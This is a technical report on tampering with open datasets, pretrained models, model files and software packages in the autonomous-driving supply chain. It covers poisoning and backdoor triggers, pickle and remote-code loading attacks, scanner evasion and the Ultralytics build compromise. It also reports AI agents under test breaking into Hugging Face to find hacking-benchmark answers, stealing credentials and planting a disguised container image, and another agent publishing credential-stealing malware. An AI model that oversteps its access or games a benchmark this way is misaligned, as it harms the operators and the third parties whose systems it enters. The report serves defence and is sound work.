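# Tampering with open datasets and pretrained models used in autonomous driving

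## What driving systems take from open sources

An automated driving system relies on trained models to find the road, other vehicles and people ahead, and increasingly to choose the path. Most developers build these models from traffic recordings published by a university or company, start with a network someone else has trained, and train it further with free software that outsiders maintain. Each of these is an artefact, meaning a file or set of files that one party publishes and others reuse. Many come from model hubs, which are websites that host models and datasets for download. Hugging Face is the best known.

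Anyone who alters a dataset or pretrained model before a developer downloads it may change how the finished driving model behaves, without access to the developer's offices or the car. Evidence about such tampering comes from real incidents, laboratory experiments on driving models, and experiments on other systems. These sources carry different weight because an attack that works on a chatbot may fail on a driving model, and laboratory attacks on driving models may never have happened to a manufacturer.

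### Recordings and labels

KITTI is the oldest of the well-known driving datasets. *Are we ready for autonomous driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) describes 389 image pairs for measuring depth and motion, 39.2 kilometres of driving sequences and more than 200,000 three-dimensional object annotations. Geiger and colleagues publish the dataset under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A second copy is on Amazon's cloud, and its entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, *KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite*, lists a Max Planck campus in Tübingen as its manager.

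nuScenes, from the driving company Motional, holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with about 1.4 million three-dimensional boxes around objects. It is free for non-commercial use, and Motional licenses it to companies separately. The perception part of the Waymo Open Dataset has 2,030 segments of 20 seconds, or some eleven hours, under Waymo's own non-commercial licence. OpenDV is a different sort of collection: roughly 2,000 hours of driving video, most of it from YouTube, which researchers use to train world models (models that predict how a traffic scene will develop). Its makers distribute a list of videos and download scripts, so the footage stays under its uploaders' terms.

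NVIDIA publishes the Physical AI dataset, which contains 306,152 clips of 20 seconds each (1,700 hours) from 25 countries and takes up 133 terabytes, according to *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA's fact sheet on its driving models. The licence, which NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* reproduces in full, allows commercial work but limits use to internal development of automated driving with NVIDIA technology. It expires twelve months after download.

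The free versions of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open are licensed for research, and a company that trained a product on them would breach their terms. The datasets still reach industry indirectly. Researchers train models on them and publish the resulting checkpoints (files that store a model's learned parameters, or weights), and engineers choose designs by their scores on these datasets.

A developer who uses any of these datasets trusts that the labels match the images and that nobody has changed the files since publication. Checking by eye is impractical at this scale. The Physical AI dataset has 1,700 hours of driving recorded by seven cameras, which makes 11,900 hours of video, or nearly six years of full-time viewing for one person. The dataset also changes. In January 2026 NVIDIA listed 1,727 hours, with lidar (a laser scanner) on every clip; the August figures are 1,700 hours, with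 lidar on 298,326 of the clips. Nothing about this suggests tampering, but two developers who trained on the dataset may have used different files.

NVIDIA's licence makes it even harder to investigate a model after training. The company supplies the data as is, forbids redistribution, and can require users to switch to an updated version and delete the old one. A developer who suspects a model two years later may no longer have the recordings used to train it. The licence also treats the dataset's features and any benchmarking results as confidential, which on a plain reading could discourage users from publishing anomalies they find.

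### The pretrained model

Many camera-based detectors start from a backbone, the pretrained part of a network that turns raw images or point clouds into features for later parts. A common choice is ResNet, with weights learned from ordinary photographs. A newer practice is to start from a model that can already drive. The most prominent example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo family of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and text and output actions, in this case a path to drive.

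The largest model in the family has 34 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). A backbone with 32 billion parameters, which NVIDIA took from its general-purpose Cosmos 3 models, interprets the scene. A second part with 2.3 billion parameters turns that interpretation into 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds of driving. Hugging Face lists 36 billion parameters for the model, probably because it counts them differently, but the card does not explain the discrepancy. The weights come in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and their descriptions but no program code.

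NVIDIA put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 August 2026 under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that covers fine-tuning, derivative models and commercial redistribution. It had first offered the earlier Alpamayo models for research and development only, but the August release extended the new licence to the whole family. NVIDIA's catalogue entry *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* now describes that older model as ready for commercial use. Before the change, a corrupted copy of Alpamayo would mostly have spoiled experiments. The licence now lets developers use downloaded weights in cars they sell, so a corrupted copy could end up in those cars.

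Download counts don't show how many developers have taken that route. NVIDIA counts more than 600,000 downloads as of August 2026, but that figure covers all Alpamayo models, and Marco Pavone, its director of autonomous vehicle research, warns against reading downloads as production use. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with models derived from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027.

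Developers must take nearly everything about the model on trust, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its 34 billion parameters. They also cannot retrain it from the original data, because NVIDIA keeps the training set of roughly 115,000 hours of video private. The public dataset is about 1.5 percent as large. Users must log in and accept terms before downloading, which identifies them but does not check the file they receive.

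### From training software to the vehicle

A developer needs other people's code to run the model. NVIDIA lists PyTorch, Hugging Face's Transformers library and DeepSpeed, each with a minimum version but no maximum, so two teams following the same instructions can end up running different software. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces the company's own open tools: scripts for further training, and AlpaGym, which trains a driving model by trial and error in a simulator. NVIDIA's sample code fetches the model by its name on the hub without specifying a version, so a developer gets whatever is stored under that name at the time, unless they point the program to a stored copy.

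The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the pretrained model further on its own data. The recordings come from the company's own test cars, but the labels often come from outside the company. Alpamayo 2 Super can write labels that explain why the car braked or changed lanes in each clip, and NVIDIA says this can cut annotation from months to days. Another NVIDIA model compared its labels for 8,000 internal clips with those of human experts and scored their similarity at 0.652. A separate NVIDIA labelling tool uses another outside model, either a hosted service or a local copy of Qwen, the open model family from China's Alibaba. A fault in the labelling model therefore passes into data that the developer regards as its own.

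Developers then validate the model with open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the model watches recorded scenes and proposes paths, and the tester measures how far they lie from the one the human driver took. NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds on 1,434 difficult samples, taking the best of six proposed paths each time. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, so its mistakes affect what happens next. NVIDIA used 913 reconstructed scenes for this. Both sets of scenes come from NVIDIA's own data. In the model card, NVIDIA tells developers to do further testing for their own use before deployment. This is sound advice, but testing will miss a fault that appears only in the presence of one particular object unless that object happens to be in the test.

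Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in a car. Developers use it in the data centre as a teacher, training a much smaller student model to imitate its outputs or internal features, a process called distillation. They then store the student's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. The student runs in the vehicle on NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor computer, under NVIDIA's operating system. The manufacturer trusts that the student inherited only the teacher's competence. NVIDIA also suggests using Alpamayo to grade the smaller models, which saves labour, but if Alpamayo has a hidden fault, it is unlikely to catch the same fault in a student that copied it.

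### One company for the model, the data and the hub

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. He promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require NVIDIA hardware. Hugging Face then held more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and NVIDIA was already its largest contributor. In late October, Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. As of 4 December, the companies still needed regulators' clearance and aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for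 Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

The Justice Department's questions concern competition, but common ownership also matters for tampering because it could reduce the number of independent parties able to notice a swapped file. At present NVIDIA knows what it uploaded and a separate company keeps the record of what the hub serves, so an intruder may have to deceive both to replace a model unnoticed. If NVIDIA owned the hub, a single intrusion or dishonest employee might reach both records, as well as the simulator and test scenes. This does not imply that NVIDIA would tamper with anything. Separate ownership also did not stop intruders from getting into Hugging Face in July 2026. NVIDIA may well spend more on the hub's security than the hub could alone, and Huang lists reliability and safety among the things NVIDIA can improve. A developer could recover some of the lost independence if publishers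 signed their models with keys that the hub's owner does not hold.

### Poisoning, backdoors and how researchers measure them

Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on 20,000 street photographs. Someone has slipped in 200 pictures of people carrying green umbrellas and left those people unlabelled, as if they were background. Adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves is called data poisoning. The detector may learn from these pictures to ignore anyone with a green umbrella while still detecting everyone else. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the object, pattern or situation that activates it, here the umbrella, is called its trigger.

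Poisoning and backdoors can occur separately. An attacker can poison data to make a model worse in general, without adding a trigger. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing a model's weights directly, which leaves no poisoned data to find.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. If the tampered detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in such inputs and an otherwise identical untampered detector finds 952, the developer has no reason to worry, which is what the attacker wants. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If the trigger is a green umbrella and the detector misses 90 of 100 people carrying one, the rate is 90 percent.

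Attack success rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers define success the same way. If a tampered model misses 90 of 100 people carrying umbrellas, an untampered version might still miss 30 of them, because umbrellas hide heads. Counting every miss gives a success rate of 90 percent. Counting only the 70 people the untampered model detected, of whom the tampered model misses 60, gives 86 percent. For a model that outputs a path, success could mean a failure to brake or a deviation of more than some number of metres, and the choice of threshold changes the result.

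### Three attackers in the supply chain, and one on the road

A data attacker can change recordings or labels but cannot control how the developer trains. The changes have to remain effective after whatever filtering, resizing and mixing with other data the developer applies, and the attacker usually cannot check whether they do. However, a single altered dataset can affect every model trained on it.

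A model attacker alters an existing checkpoint or publishes a new one under a plausible name. Because the attacker controls the training, they can adjust the model until the backdoor works and accuracy on clean data looks normal. Inspecting the developer's own data won't reveal the backdoor, because the attack doesn't need to alter that data. It is unclear whether the backdoor will survive the developer's fine-tuning and distillation.

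A code attacker gets a program to run on the training machine, for instance through a software package or a model file in a format that can carry instructions. This is the most powerful position, because the attacker can alter data as the machine reads it or weights as the machine saves them, and can also steal passwords, source code and fleet recordings. The safetensors format helps against this attacker because loading the weights does not run code hidden among them, but it does not stop a model attacker, whose backdoor consists only of the weights' values.

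One break-in can put an attacker in several of these positions. Someone who steals a publisher's password for a hub may be able to replace the publisher's datasets as well as its models.

All three act before the car leaves the factory, or before its next software update. A person who sticks tape on a road sign to confuse passing cars instead exploits a weakness the model acquired through normal training. That person has altered no artefact, so a perfect record of where every file came from would not help. The two cases can look identical on the street, since a backdoor with a physical trigger also needs somebody, or chance, to put the trigger in view. To tell them apart, investigators would have to show the same scene to a comparable model trained from artefacts they trust. The weakness is probably a general one if both models fail. If only the suspect model fails, its supply chain deserves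 a closer look, though two models trained without tampering can also differ on a single scene.

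## Malicious code in model files and dataset loaders

Some common checkpoint formats hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions while it opens the file. This lets an attacker start a program when a developer loads a downloaded checkpoint, even if the developer never trains or runs the model. An attacker can use datasets and the small configuration files that come with a model in the same way.

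### How a pickle file runs a program

Python, the usual programming language for machine learning, has a built-in format named pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, such as a list of labels or a neural network. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python runs the instructions in order.

One kind of instruction looks up a function by name in the software installed on the machine, and another calls that function with values from the file. A legitimate checkpoint uses the pair to call, for example, the PyTorch function that turns a block of bytes back into a grid of weights. But the interpreter does not check that the function is related to weights. If the file names the function that passes commands to the operating system, the interpreter calls it with the access rights of whoever opened the file.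 PyTorch's notice to developers, *BC-Breaking Change*, calls pickle inherently unsafe for this reason.

A model file can contain malicious code alongside genuine weights. The file then loads normally and the model detects cars as well as it should, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository whose two weight files, once loaded, opened a command shell, collected sensitive files and settings, and connected to outside servers.

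Driving research uses pickle heavily. PyTorch's usual checkpoint files, which end in .pt or .pth, contain pickles. BEVFormer, a research model that builds a bird's-eye view of the road from camera images, and UniAD, which also plans a path, are both distributed as .pth files. UniAD also provides preprocessed nuScenes annotations as pickle files. Opening these files carries the same risk as running an unknown program, though a developer may think of them as labels.

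### PyTorch's safer loading mode

PyTorch has an option, weights_only, that limits the interpreter to a short list of functions and classes needed to rebuild weights. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. PyTorch made this option the default as a security measure in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Before that, users had to turn it on.

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even with the restricted loading mode switched on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, as the finder points out in the report reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch*, so the flaw affected users who had taken the recommended precaution. Version 2.6 fixed it, but a different flaw remained in the same loader until version 2.10, so teams still using 2.6 are exposed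 to it. A malicious checkpoint could exploit this second flaw to corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code, according to a bug report at Debian, the Linux distribution.

The 2025 flaw mattered to people who build perception systems. Ultralytics, the company behind the current YOLO object detectors, warned its users about the flaw in its *Community Notice* and gave its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The company told them to upgrade if they could, and in any case to load weights only from official and trusted sources.

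Old research code often can't use the safer mode. BEVFormer's installation instructions were written for PyTorch 1.9.1, a 2021 release that predates the option, and teams reproducing published results tend to keep the original versions. Newer code sometimes turns the mode off. Some YOLO checkpoints contain Ultralytics' own classes, which are not on PyTorch's list of permitted classes, so PyTorch 2.6 would not load them. The quick fix is to restore unrestricted loading on the grounds that the file comes from the official release, but this reasoning holds only if the developer actually received the official release. Adding the missing classes to the list and leaving the restriction on would be safer.

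The option also covers only PyTorch's own loading function, so it doesn't protect against malicious code in annotation files like UniAD's, which programs open with Python's pickle module.

### Code that comes with a model or dataset

When the standard libraries do not include a model's architecture, the publisher adds Python files to the repository and names them in the model's configuration. The loader downloads and imports these files, and importing a Python file runs its code.

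Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to stop at this point unless the user has set an option called trust_remote_code to true. The user is meant to read the code before approving it, but someone who needs the model will probably set the option without reading the code. PyTorch has a similar service, torch.hub, which engineers often use to fetch vision backbones. By default, it used to run code from unknown repositories after showing only a warning. Since version 2.11, it asks the user to confirm, according to the release notes in PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

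The check for custom code can also fail. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) examined diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and video. The library fetched a model's configuration and checked whether the repository specified custom code to run. It then fetched the remaining files in a separate request and determined again which code to run. Any code that the check missed but the loader recognized would run without the user's approval.

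Zaban and Shani found two ways to exploit this. In the first, the attacker only had to include a file with a particular name in the repository, which the check ignored and the loader executed. The model still worked, so the user would notice nothing. In the second, the attacker had to change the repository between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in their tests. That gap is too short to target one chosen victim, but the attack could occasionally succeed with a popular model that many people download. Another researcher reported three variants, including one in which loading a model from a local folder skipped the check entirely.

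Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). Zaban and Shani published the details almost three months later, on 27 July, so users who kept the library current were already protected. Zaban and Shani do not report any attack that used the flaws.

Diffusers is relevant to driving developers who generate artificial street scenes because it can run some of NVIDIA's earlier Cosmos world models. Flaws in Transformers, a related library, affect driving more directly because Alpamayo requires it. Zaban and Shani found that after a user approves a model's custom code, Transformers sometimes fetches the newest version of that code instead of the version the user reviewed. It prints a warning but still runs the code. In June, CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables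 stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) reported a separate flaw, in which a harmless-looking setting in a model's configuration bypassed trust_remote_code even when the user had set it to false.

Zaban and Shani advise users to pin a revision, which means telling the loader which version of a repository to fetch. Developers who use NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo have to add the pin themselves. Pinning prevents the loader from fetching code that an attacker adds later, but it does not help if the pinned version was already malicious.

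Datasets used to carry code in much the same way. A dataset on Hugging Face could include a Python script that downloaded and arranged its files, and the company's datasets library ran that script on the user's machine. Hugging Face removed support for these scripts in version 4.0 of the library, in July 2025. Most of the large driving datasets are instead read with separate software that developers install as a package. A year after the removal, Hugging Face found that datasets could still be harmful without the scripts.

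### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Alpamayo's weights come as safetensors files, which hold only numbers and a table giving the name, shape and position of each block of weights, so the pickle attack does not work on them. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that its listed blocks do not fill exactly, so a file with a program appended to the end will not load.

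Hugging Face's main libraries now save models in the safetensors format by default, but older pickle files still load, according to Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*. A developer who wants the protection of safetensors therefore has to make sure the loader picks that file when a repository contains both formats.

The format covers only the weights, which can still contain a backdoor. The configuration beside them can still refer to custom code. Models that read text also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's words before the model receives them.

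Converting a pickle to safetensors is itself risky because someone has to open the pickle first. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that they could take over Hugging Face's conversion service, according to Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*. An attacker could have altered the models users submitted and sent malicious change requests from the service to any repository on the hub. A developer with an old .pth file is better off converting it on a machine with no stored passwords or network connection.

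### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets on its own servers, partly so that visitors can preview a few rows. In July 2026 intruders exploited this by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes two code-execution paths: a dataset loader that accepted remote code and a flaw in the handling of dataset configurations. The intruders used these to run commands on a processing worker, one of the machines that read datasets.

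Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) corrected one part of this account on 27 July. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one of the two paths only read files. It used HDF5, a format for large arrays of measurements, in which a file can point to data stored elsewhere on the disk. The server followed such a pointer and returned its own settings, including passwords, as though they were part of the dataset. The other path ran code through a template in the dataset's configuration. A template is text with blanks for the computer to fill in, and the server evaluated the expressions in those blanks without limiting what they could do.

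The intruders used the worker to take control of the underlying machine and copied credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and clusters (groups of servers that work as one system). They then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark, and they were looking for the benchmark's solutions.

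According to a later technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. On 13 July they also modified a private source repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed before anyone merged or released it.

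Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that run on the hub). It also checked published packages and container images and found them clean. In the July timeline, it added that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the benchmark. These findings are reassuring for anyone who downloaded a driving model that month, but they rest largely on the company's own records, in systems where the intruders had gained wide access. A developer who had kept hashes of their files from before 9 July could check their own copies without relying on those records.

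According to OpenAI, one of the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the hub. An intruder could have searched those accounts for a model to corrupt. On OpenAI's own systems, the agents placed their own container image in a software cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no sign that any other job had fetched or run it.

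Driving companies that accept outside recordings face a similar risk if their servers open the files automatically to make previews, convert formats or check labels. Some driving datasets also use HDF5. In 2016, comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance systems, used it for its first public driving dataset.

### Malicious models found in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five contained malicious models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times.

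All five were language models in GGUF, a format popular for running chatbots on personal computers. The larger of the two campaigns hid a Windows program after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that ordinary loading software does not read. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would begin its answers with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack and start the hidden program. In the other campaign, a trigger phrase in the user's message caused the template to add a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

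The larger campaign's models went up on 22 and 24 November, and the attacker changed the templates on the 26th, so anyone who inspected them on the first day would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face then disabled the models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

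The figure of five out of 3.3 million covers only tricks with GGUF files, and according to Faisal, only 226,310 of the repositories held any such files. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Many of these are probably harmless files that use an unusual function. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many malicious models the hub contains.

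JFrog, another security company, described a case on 24 November. An AI agent had published a fake language model whose configuration pointed the loader to malicious Python files, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The same code was also hidden in two pickle files. PyTorch's default mode would have blocked the pickles, but anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code enabled would have run the code before the loader read any weights. The code collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. It first ran on the machine that had built it, and leaked the agent's keys 14 seconds after the upload. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no other victims.

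These discoveries concern language models, and the diffusers flaws concern image and video models. None of them is evidence of an attack on a driving developer, but some of the methods would also work against driving models. Malicious pickles work just as well in an object detector's checkpoint as in a chatbot's, and custom code can come with any model that a developer loads through Transformers or torch.hub. A vision-language-action model may also have a chat template, and someone who altered it could add words to the model's instructions. Experiments would be needed to show how those words affect the path it drives. The trick with the printed command is much less of a threat, because a person would have to read the model's answer and paste part of it into a terminal.

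### What the code could do on a training machine

The simplest use of malicious code is to steal keys, as the code in the JFrog case did. Training servers often hold keys to the storage where a company keeps its fleet recordings, and sometimes to its account on a model hub.

Malicious code that alters training data is harder to spot. Suppose a training program reads street images, resizes them and passes them to the model with their labels. Malicious code in that program could remove the label from every cyclist in a yellow jacket just before the data reaches the model. The files on disk would not change, so their hashes would still match the publisher's, and an engineer who later checked the dataset would find the cyclists correctly labelled.

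The code could also change the weights when the program saves them at the end of training. If the company then signs the checkpoint, the signature will be valid because the company did produce that file. To catch the change, someone would have to compare the checkpoint with a model trained on a clean machine, but even two training runs without tampering rarely give identical weights, so a difference alone would not prove tampering.

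Malicious code could do these things, but the cases above do not show anyone doing them to a driving model. The best-known sabotage of model training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project of its commercial technology team, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

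Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage disrupted training on more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called a serious exaggeration. The posts also alleged that the intern had hidden code in checkpoint files, so that it ran when colleagues loaded the files and spoiled their experiments. ByteDance's statement did not confirm this method. When PyTorch announced the safer default, it nevertheless cited the case as an example of what pickle makes possible. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

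Even the confirmed part of the story matters to developers of autonomous driving systems, because the intern worked inside the company. Teams often share checkpoints internally, and few people would treat a colleague's file as an unknown program.

### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with ClamAV (an ordinary antivirus program), a scanner from Protect AI, and Picklescan. According to HiddenLayer, it has also sent files to VirusTotal, which checks them with many antivirus products.

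Picklescan reads the instructions in a pickle without running them. It checks the functions that the file would call against a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs explains that this misses any dangerous function nobody has thought to list, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx found unlisted functions that could run code. ReversingLabs also found malicious models that Picklescan could not read properly because the pickle files were damaged. Python runs a pickle's instructions one at a time, so it can run a malicious one before it reaches the damage and stops with an error. For one of these models, ClamAV and Protect AI's scanner found no problem and Picklescan apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. Hugging Face later changed Picklescan to handle damaged files.

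Pickle scanners also can't catch attacks that don't use pickle files. The second model in the JFrog case had no weights, only a configuration and Python code, and ThreatRoundup says the hub gave no warning about it. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI release with a malicious loading script was downloaded more than 200,000 times before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Even a correct warning may not prevent downloads. Hugging Face had already flagged the malicious weight files as unsafe when Ali reported them, but anyone could still download them.

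Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 model files are malicious and a scanner catches eight of the 10. A clean result then lowers the chance that a file is malicious from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,000. This is useful, but the scanner will mostly catch careless attackers who reuse known methods. A clean scan provides very little assurance against someone who wants to get into a particular car maker, because that attacker can run the same free tools before uploading the file and keep changing it until the tools detect nothing.

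None of these tools tests how a model behaves, so a clean scan also says nothing about backdoors in the weights.

Developers can do better by limiting what a bad file can reach. They can insist on safetensors, read any custom code before approving it, and open unfamiliar files on a machine that holds no credentials. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it, which would have contained the stolen keys in the JFrog case. At Hugging Face, a system that looks for unusual activity raised the first alarm in July. Such a system may detect a training job that contacts an unknown server, but it is much less likely to detect one that stays offline and changes a few labels in memory.

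## Attacks on the software packages that train perception models

An attacker can also get code onto a training machine by tampering with the software that reads the models and datasets. Developers install this software by name, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site with about 864,000 packages. They update it often, and it has full access to the training data and the weights. In December 2024 an attacker put malicious code into four releases of Ultralytics, the package that provides the YOLO object detectors.

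### From source code to installed package

Most open-source projects keep their source code on GitHub, where anyone can read it. An outsider who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before accepting. But users rarely install that source code directly. To release a new version, the project runs an automated workflow that starts a temporary machine, copies the source code to it, builds a package and uploads it to PyPI. Users then download the package with a program such as pip.

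Reviewers read the repository, but users run the package, and pip does not check that the two match. An attacker who briefly controls the build machine can add code that never appears in the repository, and one who has the project's upload credentials can skip the build and upload their own package.

Those credentials come in two kinds. The older kind is an access token, a long password that the project stores on GitHub and that may work until somebody revokes it. The newer kind, used in a system called trusted publishing, is a short-lived credential that GitHub issues to one particular workflow. Nesbitt (2026) found about 56,000 repositories that use the standard GitHub tool for uploading to PyPI. Only about 22 percent had switched to trusted publishing by May 2026.

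### How the attacker got into Ultralytics

Ultralytics had a formatting workflow that ran with the project's own privileges whenever anyone, even a stranger, opened a pull request. One step inserted the name of the contributor's branch (their working copy of the code) into a command line. If the name contained a command, the build machine would run it.

The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported this flaw in August 2024. Ultralytics fixed it the same day but reintroduced it ten days later, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

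On the evening of 4 December, an account named openimbot opened two pull requests with commands in their branch names. The commands fetched a script that stole access tokens and other secrets from the build machine and altered the build cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later runs don't have to download them again. Ultralytics' publishing workflow used the same cache, so its next release build restored the altered files, which added a cryptocurrency miner to the package.

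The resulting version, 8.3.41, appeared less than an hour after the second pull request. Within three hours, a user complained that Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's computers, had blocked their account for mining. Early the next morning, another user noticed that the package differed from the code on GitHub.

The maintainers then released version 8.3.42 as a fix, but they had not found the source of the problem, and ReversingLabs found the same malicious code in the new version. Version 8.3.43, released later that day, was clean.

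Ultralytics had adopted trusted publishing by then, but an old access token still worked. On 7 December the attacker used it to upload two more versions directly to PyPI.

| Version | Upload (UTC) | Time until removal | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Ran a miner when a program created a YOLO model |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | The same |
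| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Sent system settings and a list of files to the attacker when a program imported the package |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Ran a miner on Linux machines when a program imported the package |

The available download figures cover all versions of the package, not just the four malicious ones. ReversingLabs gives a total of about 60 million downloads at the time, and BeyondMachines reports more than 260,000 in 24 hours. At least one malicious version was available for about 22 hours in total. At the rate BeyondMachines reports, users would have downloaded roughly 240,000 copies of all versions in that time, so they probably downloaded far fewer malicious copies. The package remains popular, with 5.3 million downloads in a recent 30-day period, according to pepy.tech's *ultralytics*.

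Version 8.3.45 left better evidence of who installed it. It sent its data to a free web service that kept only the first 100 requests to each address, and *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes the logs. The Linux log began 51 seconds after the upload and was full 43 seconds later. Its 100 requests included 44 from GitHub's build machines, four from Amazon's SageMaker and two from Colab, so many of the first victims were probably automated jobs that installed the newest version without anyone deciding to upgrade.

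### What the publishing records showed

The first two malicious releases came with valid attestations, which are signed statements of how, where and from what an artefact was made. The attestations recorded the genuine Ultralytics repository and workflow, the exact source code version, and the time. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, this meant the malicious code had to come from either the repository or the build. It was not in the public repository, so investigators looked at the build and traced the code to the cache.

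Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations, and no activity in the repository explained their release, which showed that someone had uploaded them with a token. Nesbitt writes that the first wave also used a stored token, but PyPI, which holds the upload records, attributes it to the project's normal publishing workflow.

Glenn Jocher, Ultralytics' chief executive, said the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the attestation system, disagreed (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). Ultralytics' own workflow had produced valid attestations, and PyPI had verified them correctly.

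The attestations were accurate even though the package was malicious. An attestation links a package to a workflow and a version of the source code, and both links remain correct even if something on the build machine changes the package during the build. A user who checked the attestations for 8.3.41 before installing it would have found no problem.

The same check on 8.3.45 would have found no attestation. But installers did not check for attestations automatically, and in December 2024 only about 9 percent of the most-downloaded packages had them for their latest release. A missing attestation would have stood out only to someone who knew that earlier Ultralytics releases had them.

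### What the same access would have allowed

The malicious releases mined the cryptocurrency Monero, except for 8.3.45, which collected information. PyPI, Snyk, ReversingLabs, and Schulz and colleagues report no altered detections. Some users suspected Ultralytics' model files because scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several of them, but Schulz and colleagues concluded that a legitimate function call had caused false alarms.

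Woodruff said Ultralytics had been "very lucky" that the attacker only added a miner. Mining uses so much computing power that victims noticed it within hours. Code that only changed a few labels could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The attacker's code was in the file that defines the YOLO model, in a package that developers use to train, test and run detectors. The code could have altered labels or weights during training. It could also have discarded certain detections, such as pedestrians at the edge of the image, each time the model ran, and changed the test results to hide the missed pedestrians. Running the finished model in separate software would expose code that alters detections or scores, but a backdoor already in the weights would remain.

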